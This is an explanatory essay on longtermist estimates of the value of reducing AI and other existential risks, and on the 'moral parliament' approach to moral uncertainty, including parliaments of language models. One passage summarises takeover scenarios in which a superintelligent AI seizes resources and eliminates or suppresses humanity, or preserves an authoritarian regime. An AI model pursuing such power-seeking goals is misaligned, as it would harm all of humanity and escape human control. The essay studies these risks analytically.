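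That judgment also depends on when it was made. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spent under $30 million a year on it. At that rate, $1 billion would have lasted more than thirty years. As funding grows, the cheapest opportunities go first, so each further billion should achieve less. On the restricted estimate, a 1% reduction in risk would have to cost $4 trillion before spending on AI did no better than spending on bednets, but a much smaller rise in cost could make pandemics the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, likewise distinguishes the minimal view that the standard arguments support from one that would justify much larger investment.

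Someone who accepts the surveys may not need to count future lives to favour spending on AI over bednets. At a 5% risk, a 1% reduction lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, spending $1 billion to achieve that reduction saves 4 million of them in expectation, or 0.4 per $100. That is 16 times as many as bednets save. At the 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume, the figure is only 0.008 per $100, which is fewer than bednets save, so the case for AI depends on including future lives, and therefore on Newberry's total.

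### When the lives remain but the value goes

A count of lives can miss what is bad about an AI catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill describe two kinds. In one, a superintelligent AI seeks resources and protection against threats to its goals, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses such an AI to dominate the world, then hands power to an AI that preserves the regime's ideology. An AI can copy itself and doesn't age, so either outcome could last as long as civilisation does.

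If humanity lost its future to AI, the universe would not have to be empty. More resources help with almost any goal, and a large workforce helps to gather and use them, so the AI might settle the stars and fill them with digital workers. If those workers have the moral standing of people, Newberry's unit includes all of them. The number of lives could then match or exceed the number in the future humanity lost, even if every worker suffered.

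The loss in such a case is the difference in how well the lives go. If 10^24 beings have lives worth half as much as the lives they replaced, the loss is equivalent to 5 × 10^23 good lives, even though the number of beings is the same. Greaves and MacAskill avoid the problem by assuming the catastrophe is at least as bad as extinction. This is an assumption about value, not numbers, and it could be too strong for some takeovers if the AI's successors flourish. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* extends the worry to futures without a takeover, in which mistaken views about wellbeing or the treatment of digital beings could lose much of the possible value. Preventing extinction and improving the future are therefore separate tasks, and work on AI may help with both, unlike asteroid detection.

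### The risk in later centuries

Multiplying a reduction in this century's risk by 10^14 lives assumes that the risk in later centuries is low. An expected future of a million years corresponds to a constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think today's risk is high should not assume without argument that later risk will be low.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) distinguishes the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk over many. If every century has a risk r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, given 10^16 lives over the next billion years. His calculation works if the reduction is in cumulative risk. But a billion years is 10 million centuries,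 and humanity would need a risk below about 2 in a million in each century to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Bostrom's reduction could therefore require the risk per century to fall about a hundred thousandfold, and no one alive now can control the risk in most of those centuries.

Thorstad's second objection is that a world saved from one catastrophe remains exposed to all the others. Another of his papers, *High risk, low reward*, gives a simple model of this background risk. If the risk r is 20% per century, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three 0.512, and so on. These chances sum to (1 − r)/r, or 4, so humanity can expect only four more centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 4 × 10^10 lives instead of 10^14.

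Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI lowers the risk of catastrophe this century by one in a trillion. Multiplying that by 4 × 10^10 lives gives 0.04 lives per $100, down from 100. Adding the present century's lives raises the figure to 0.05. With a background risk of 1% per century, the result is about 1 life per $100, and with 0.1% it is about 10.

The same correction weakens the case for preventing pandemics. In one published model that Thorstad examines, biosecurity costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the background risk is 20% and the reduction in risk lasts only for this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

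At 0.04 lives per $100, spending on AI risk is still slightly more cost-effective than bednets, but it would be less so if its assumed effectiveness were halved. But it is odd to combine a 20% total risk with a 0.1% risk from AI. *High risk, low reward* observes that people who think existential risk is high generally attribute most of it to threats such as AI and engineered pathogens. If AI accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points, the same 1% reduction yields 2 lives per $100, or 80 times as many as bednets. Thorstad's correction makes the stakes much less than astronomical, but someone pessimistic about AI can accept it and still prioritize AI over bednets.

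Falling birth rates could reduce the figure as much as background risk does. If only 30 billion people are still to be born, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions give 0.03 lives per $100. Thorstad also cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that in that case wars and famines could affect the number of future lives a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Their chapter appears in the same 2025 volume as Greaves and MacAskill's.

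### Whether the danger passes

Thorstad's low figures depend on the risk staying high. If the risk is instead 20% per century for two centuries and then drops permanently to 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving the second century is 0.8, and humanity would then last about 10,000 more centuries on average. The AI figure returns to about 80 lives per $100. It falls to about 13 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and back to 0.05 if the period lasts fifty, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

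Even a 1% credence in the two-century version is enough for about 0.8 lives per $100, more than thirty times the yield of bednets, so nobody has to be confident that safety is coming. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on a forum about effective altruism, makes this argument with rougher numbers. It supposes a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one catastrophe and before another struck. Together, these assumptions make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable. On the restricted estimate, work on AI risk would drop from 100 lives per $100 to 1, still well ahead of bednets. Past asteroid detection would drop to 0.0005 and pandemic prevention to 0.0002, so they would be competitive only if the future were larger.

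This reply works well against anyone who is certain that risk will stay at 20%. But it still needs a reason to take existential security seriously, and *High risk, low reward* argues that the usual reasons are weak. One reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In the model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the most feared risks come from new technology. It also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Safety technologies can also be dangerous, since a method of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it.

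The forum reply's argument relies on advanced AI making humanity safe. *High risk, low reward* leaves that possibility aside as too complicated to settle in a paper. If the reply is right, AI differs from asteroids and pandemics in more than how much risk it poses this century, because a well-designed system could also protect against later dangers. But as a commenter on the reply points out, the argument then also assumes that a technology powerful enough to remove almost every other risk is possible and that people will use it well. Those who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to accept that assumption.

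### Small chances of an enormous future

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on a near-term programme that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. He works out how low the long-run risk must be for preventing extinction to do more good. In his model, the benefit of preventing extinction lasts until some later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe or the rise of a new civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway.

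If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction does more good when the chance of such an event is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. If humanity stays on Earth, the chance must be below 0.0000012% a year. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding.

Tarsney deliberately made the comparison hard for longtermism. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its resources to survival for a thousand years, it would improve its chances by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of this, or 2 in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI implies an improvement of 1 in 100 million for the same money, which is 500,000 times more. Using their number in Tarsney's model raises the Earthbound threshold to about 0.6% a year, or 45% a century. Disagreement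 about how much $1 million can achieve therefore matters as much here as disagreement about future risk.

Tarsney then assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities instead of relying on single guesses. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance. If it happens, he gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will occur less often than once in a million years. Those two probabilities alone make preventing extinction 47 times as valuable as the near-term programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will use the full power of stars to run digital minds raises the ratio above 100 billion.

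Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes the test if we simply maximise expected value, but that the result may depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less. Many people think it is a mistake to let so small a probability decide a choice, however large the stakes. Philosophers call doing so fanaticism. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by the probability of the best and worst outcomes that one would have to ignore before the near-term programme came out ahead. He puts this at 10^-8 or more on more optimistic assumptions about what money can achieve and how settlement will go.

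This worry affects Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI less than it might seem from the larger totals, because on their restricted estimate the case doesn't depend on space settlement or digital persons. On that estimate, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Using Newberry's inputs, the asteroid search has the same chance of averting an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across.

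## The moral parliament: Newberry and Ord on choosing between moral theories

The longtermist calculations of Greaves and MacAskill assume that total welfare is what matters. Someone who doubts this without being sure it is wrong faces moral uncertainty, which more facts about asteroids or AI won't remove. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

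Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) called it a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. The 2021 report was its first formal statement.

### Kira's dinner and three rival methods

Newberry and Ord compare methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has some credence in three forms of utilitarianism. One counts only humans, another counts all vertebrates, and the third counts all animals, including clams. She also has some credence in an absolute ban on eating pork. The table shows which dishes each theory permits.

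| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

The simplest method is to follow the theory you find most likely, so Kira would choose the pork pie. But the result depends on how you divide up the theories. Suppose you have 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so you would follow egoism, even if what it recommends is wrong under all ten versions.

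Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, and leads Kira to choose the linguine. But it ignores how much is at stake under each theory. Under Human Welfare, the stake is a slightly nicer meal, while under the other theories the choice may involve slaughtering creatures that matter or breaking an absolute rule.

The leading method, maximising expected choice-worthiness, takes account of the stakes. It scores each option by how strongly each theory favours it, then averages the scores, weighting each by one's credence in that theory. Kira's case doesn't include these scores, but Newberry and Ord think the lentil curry would plausibly win, because it avoids everything that any of the theories considers a grave wrong.

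This method requires comparing values across theories, but there is no accepted way to compare the wrong of breaking an absolute ban with a loss of welfare. One fix is to rescale the theories so that their values are equally spread out, but then adding or removing an option can change the ranking of the others. The method is also vulnerable to fanaticism. If one theory treats killing any insect, even by accident, as equal to killing a human, a tiny credence in that theory could dominate your decisions.

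### Proportional chances voting

In Newberry and Ord's preferred parliament, delegates first bargain. They can propose new options, agree on a compromise, or trade their votes on one question for votes on another. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

The lottery deals with the tyranny of the majority. If the option with the most votes always won, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. In the lottery, every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something in exchange for its votes.

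A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everybody rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This rule was already in Bostrom's post. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a case where it matters. You can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path, and you have 10% credence that you should. No compromise is possible, so a real lottery would have you push him one time in ten. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under Newberry and Ord's rule, you never push him, but your 10% credence then has no influence. The rule therefore protects minorities only where compromise is possible.

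In Kira's parliament, Human Welfare has 40 delegates, Vertebrate Welfare 30, Animal Welfare 10 and No Pork 20. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry, since no delegate would strongly object to it. They give no vote count, but if all three parties opposed to pork vote for the curry, it wins by 60 to 40.

Vertebrate Welfare's delegates seem to have little reason to agree to this. Linguine is their first choice, and moving their votes to curry would leave the pie with the same 40% chance in the lottery they expect. If they stay with linguine while No Pork's delegates, who accept either dish, vote for curry, the count is 40 for pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. The pie then wins, although 60 delegates strongly oppose it.

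A bargain over linguine looks more promising. Suppose Human Welfare's delegates value the pie at 10, linguine at 9 and curry at 0, so that the 40–30–30 lottery is worth 6.7 to them. No Pork's delegates can offer to switch from curry to linguine, which loses them nothing, if Human Welfare's delegates give up the pie. Linguine then has 90 votes and curry 10, which is worth 8.1 to Human Welfare, and Kira eats the linguine. Curry could still win if Animal Welfare's delegates traded their votes on some other question for support for curry, and Newberry and Ord allow such trades. But as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, Newberry and Ord don't specify a formal model of bargaining, and what Kira eats depends on that model.

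### Finding compromises

Newberry and Ord argue that expected choice-worthiness tends to select extreme options where a parliament would compromise. Suppose one theory assigns 10 to option A and 0 to option B, and another reverses these values. Both assign 6 to option C. If the two scales are comparable, expected choice-worthiness selects C only when your credence in each theory is between 40% and 60%. At 70% credence in the theory that favours A, the scores are 7 for A, 6 for C and 3 for B.

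A parliament with 70 delegates on one side and 30 on the other can do better by making a deal. Without one, the lottery is worth 7 to the larger party and 3 to the smaller. If the delegates agree to cast 40 votes for A and 60 for C, its value rises to 7.6 for the larger party and 3.6 for the smaller, and C wins.

If C were worth only 4 to each theory, expected choice-worthiness would never select it, because A or B always scores at least 5. Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could choose even such an option, but the delegates would have little reason to do so under the paper's own voting rule. With 50 delegates on each side, the lottery is worth 5 to both, so they would reject C unless they disliked gambling.

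### Voting cycles and the size of the question

Moral parliaments are also subject to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option you hold, a majority would vote to swap it for another. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they think accepting it is close to necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any approach to uncertainty is either reckless about small chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices in this way.

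A related difficulty is how many choices to settle in a single vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate it with Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to helping local homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless people.

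If Jenny treats these as separate questions, she should toss a coin for each under their bargaining model. On their scale from −10 to 10, the tosses together are worth an average of 0 by either theory. If she treats them as one question, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 by both. Separate votes can therefore lead to a series of decisions that is worse by every theory than another available series. Settling all of a life's decisions in one vote would prevent that, but nobody could work out the result.

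Newberry and Ord rely on common sense and would convene the parliament for well-defined choices with real moral stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a firmer rule of considering whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide both of her questions together, so under this rule she should. The rule handles her case well, but it can't account for trades that involve decisions too distant to plan.

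Political theorists don't agree on the ideal design for a parliament either. Newberry and Ord describe the rival methods as parliaments with different rules, none of which allows delegates to make deals. Following the most likely theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they accept. Maximising expected choice-worthiness is range voting, in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins.

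### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and use a standard formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, the best option is the one with the highest value of:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u is an option's value according to a theory, d is the value of what happens without a deal, and p is the credence in the theory. No exchange rate is needed, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten changes every option's score by the same factor.

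The formula needs an outcome for when negotiations fail, but imaginary negotiations have no obvious one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a lottery between the theories' favourite options, the worst result for each theory, and doing nothing, but don't settle on any. In 2019 they tentatively preferred expected choice-worthiness to bargaining. In the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

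In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd divides a person's resources between moral theories instead of giving the theories votes. He imagines a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If each theory values a dollar to its own cause five times as highly as a dollar to the other, the expected score per dollar is 3.4 for global health and 2.6 for future generations. Maximising expected choice-worthiness would therefore mean giving all the money to global health, whereas Lloyd's theory splits it 60 to 40.

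Simply splitting money between moral theories can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is gravely wrong. Half her money would pay for fertility programmes and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Their theory allows the two sides to trade, so they agree to buy bednets instead.

### What happens to enormous futures

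With a fixed exchange rate between theories, expected choice-worthiness gives total utilitarianism more weight as the future grows. Raising the number of lives at stake from 10^14 to 10^30 multiplies that weight by 10^16. In the parliament, someone with 1% credence in total utilitarianism gives it one delegate in a hundred for either number of lives.

That delegate can still achieve something by conceding on other matters. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, who might donate part of their income to existential risk research and otherwise live selfishly.

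The Nash formula gives weaker protection. Suppose a theory with 99% credence would lose a thousand times as much from failed negotiations as from giving way, while a theory with 1% credence would lose barely more from failure than from giving way. The formula can then select the unlikely theory's preferred outcome, because failed negotiations would be so much worse for its rival.

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Dai (2014) found that delegates who care most about vast populations would bargain for more votes if the universe has unlimited room for life, in exchange for fewer votes if its room is limited. If the universe turns out to be limited, they have almost no say, even though the number of lives at stake may still be enormous.

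The moral parliament doesn't change how each theory deals with uncertainty about facts. Whether humanity will settle the galaxy is a factual question, and a delegate for a theory that maximises expected value will pursue a tiny chance of it if the resulting population would be large enough. The parliament limits how much of your effort goes into such gambles, but the delegate still uses its share for them.

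Moral uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything but devotes her life to relieving their suffering because there are about 10^19 of them. The parliament restrains her only if she doubts that insect suffering matters. If she doubts instead that insects feel, her uncertainty is about a fact, and any delegate who counts all suffering equally will make the same calculation she does.

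One remedy is to give delegates to different attitudes towards risk. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* does this for charitable giving. Its delegates represent worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. Users set their credence in each worldview and choose how the parliament decides. That choice matters a great deal. Rethink Priorities applies the approach to the value of saving lives compared with raising incomes. In this case, a minority who place enormous value on life have very little influence if the parliament takes the median view, but could have much more under approval voting or expected choice-worthiness.

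### Parliaments of AI models

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* never mentions AI, although a 2023 survey, *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, credits Newberry with proposing an automated moral parliament for AI systems. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed one in *Automated Parliaments* (2023). Its delegates are language models representing utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, the others revise it in turn, and all of them score the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence in each theory, wins.

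This is range voting in Newberry and Ord's terms, so the final choice works like expected choice-worthiness. Any compromise therefore has to come from the revisions. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, which had 57.3% less error than a single model. But their delegates saw worked examples and the single model didn't, which may explain part of the gain.

Other projects borrow parts of the idea. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes ADEPT, a system in which language models with set moral outlooks or professional perspectives debate how to allocate a scarce medical machine, then vote by secret ballot. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a model guided by one ethical framework negotiates a clinical allocation with a model without one. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has a model simulate a negotiation between the people a decision affects, so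 the bargainers represent people's interests instead of moral theories.

Language models may not be faithful delegates in a moral parliament. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models become more utilitarian when they discuss moral dilemmas in groups of three than when they reason alone. If delegates shifted in the same way, utilitarianism would gain more influence than people's credence in it warrants.
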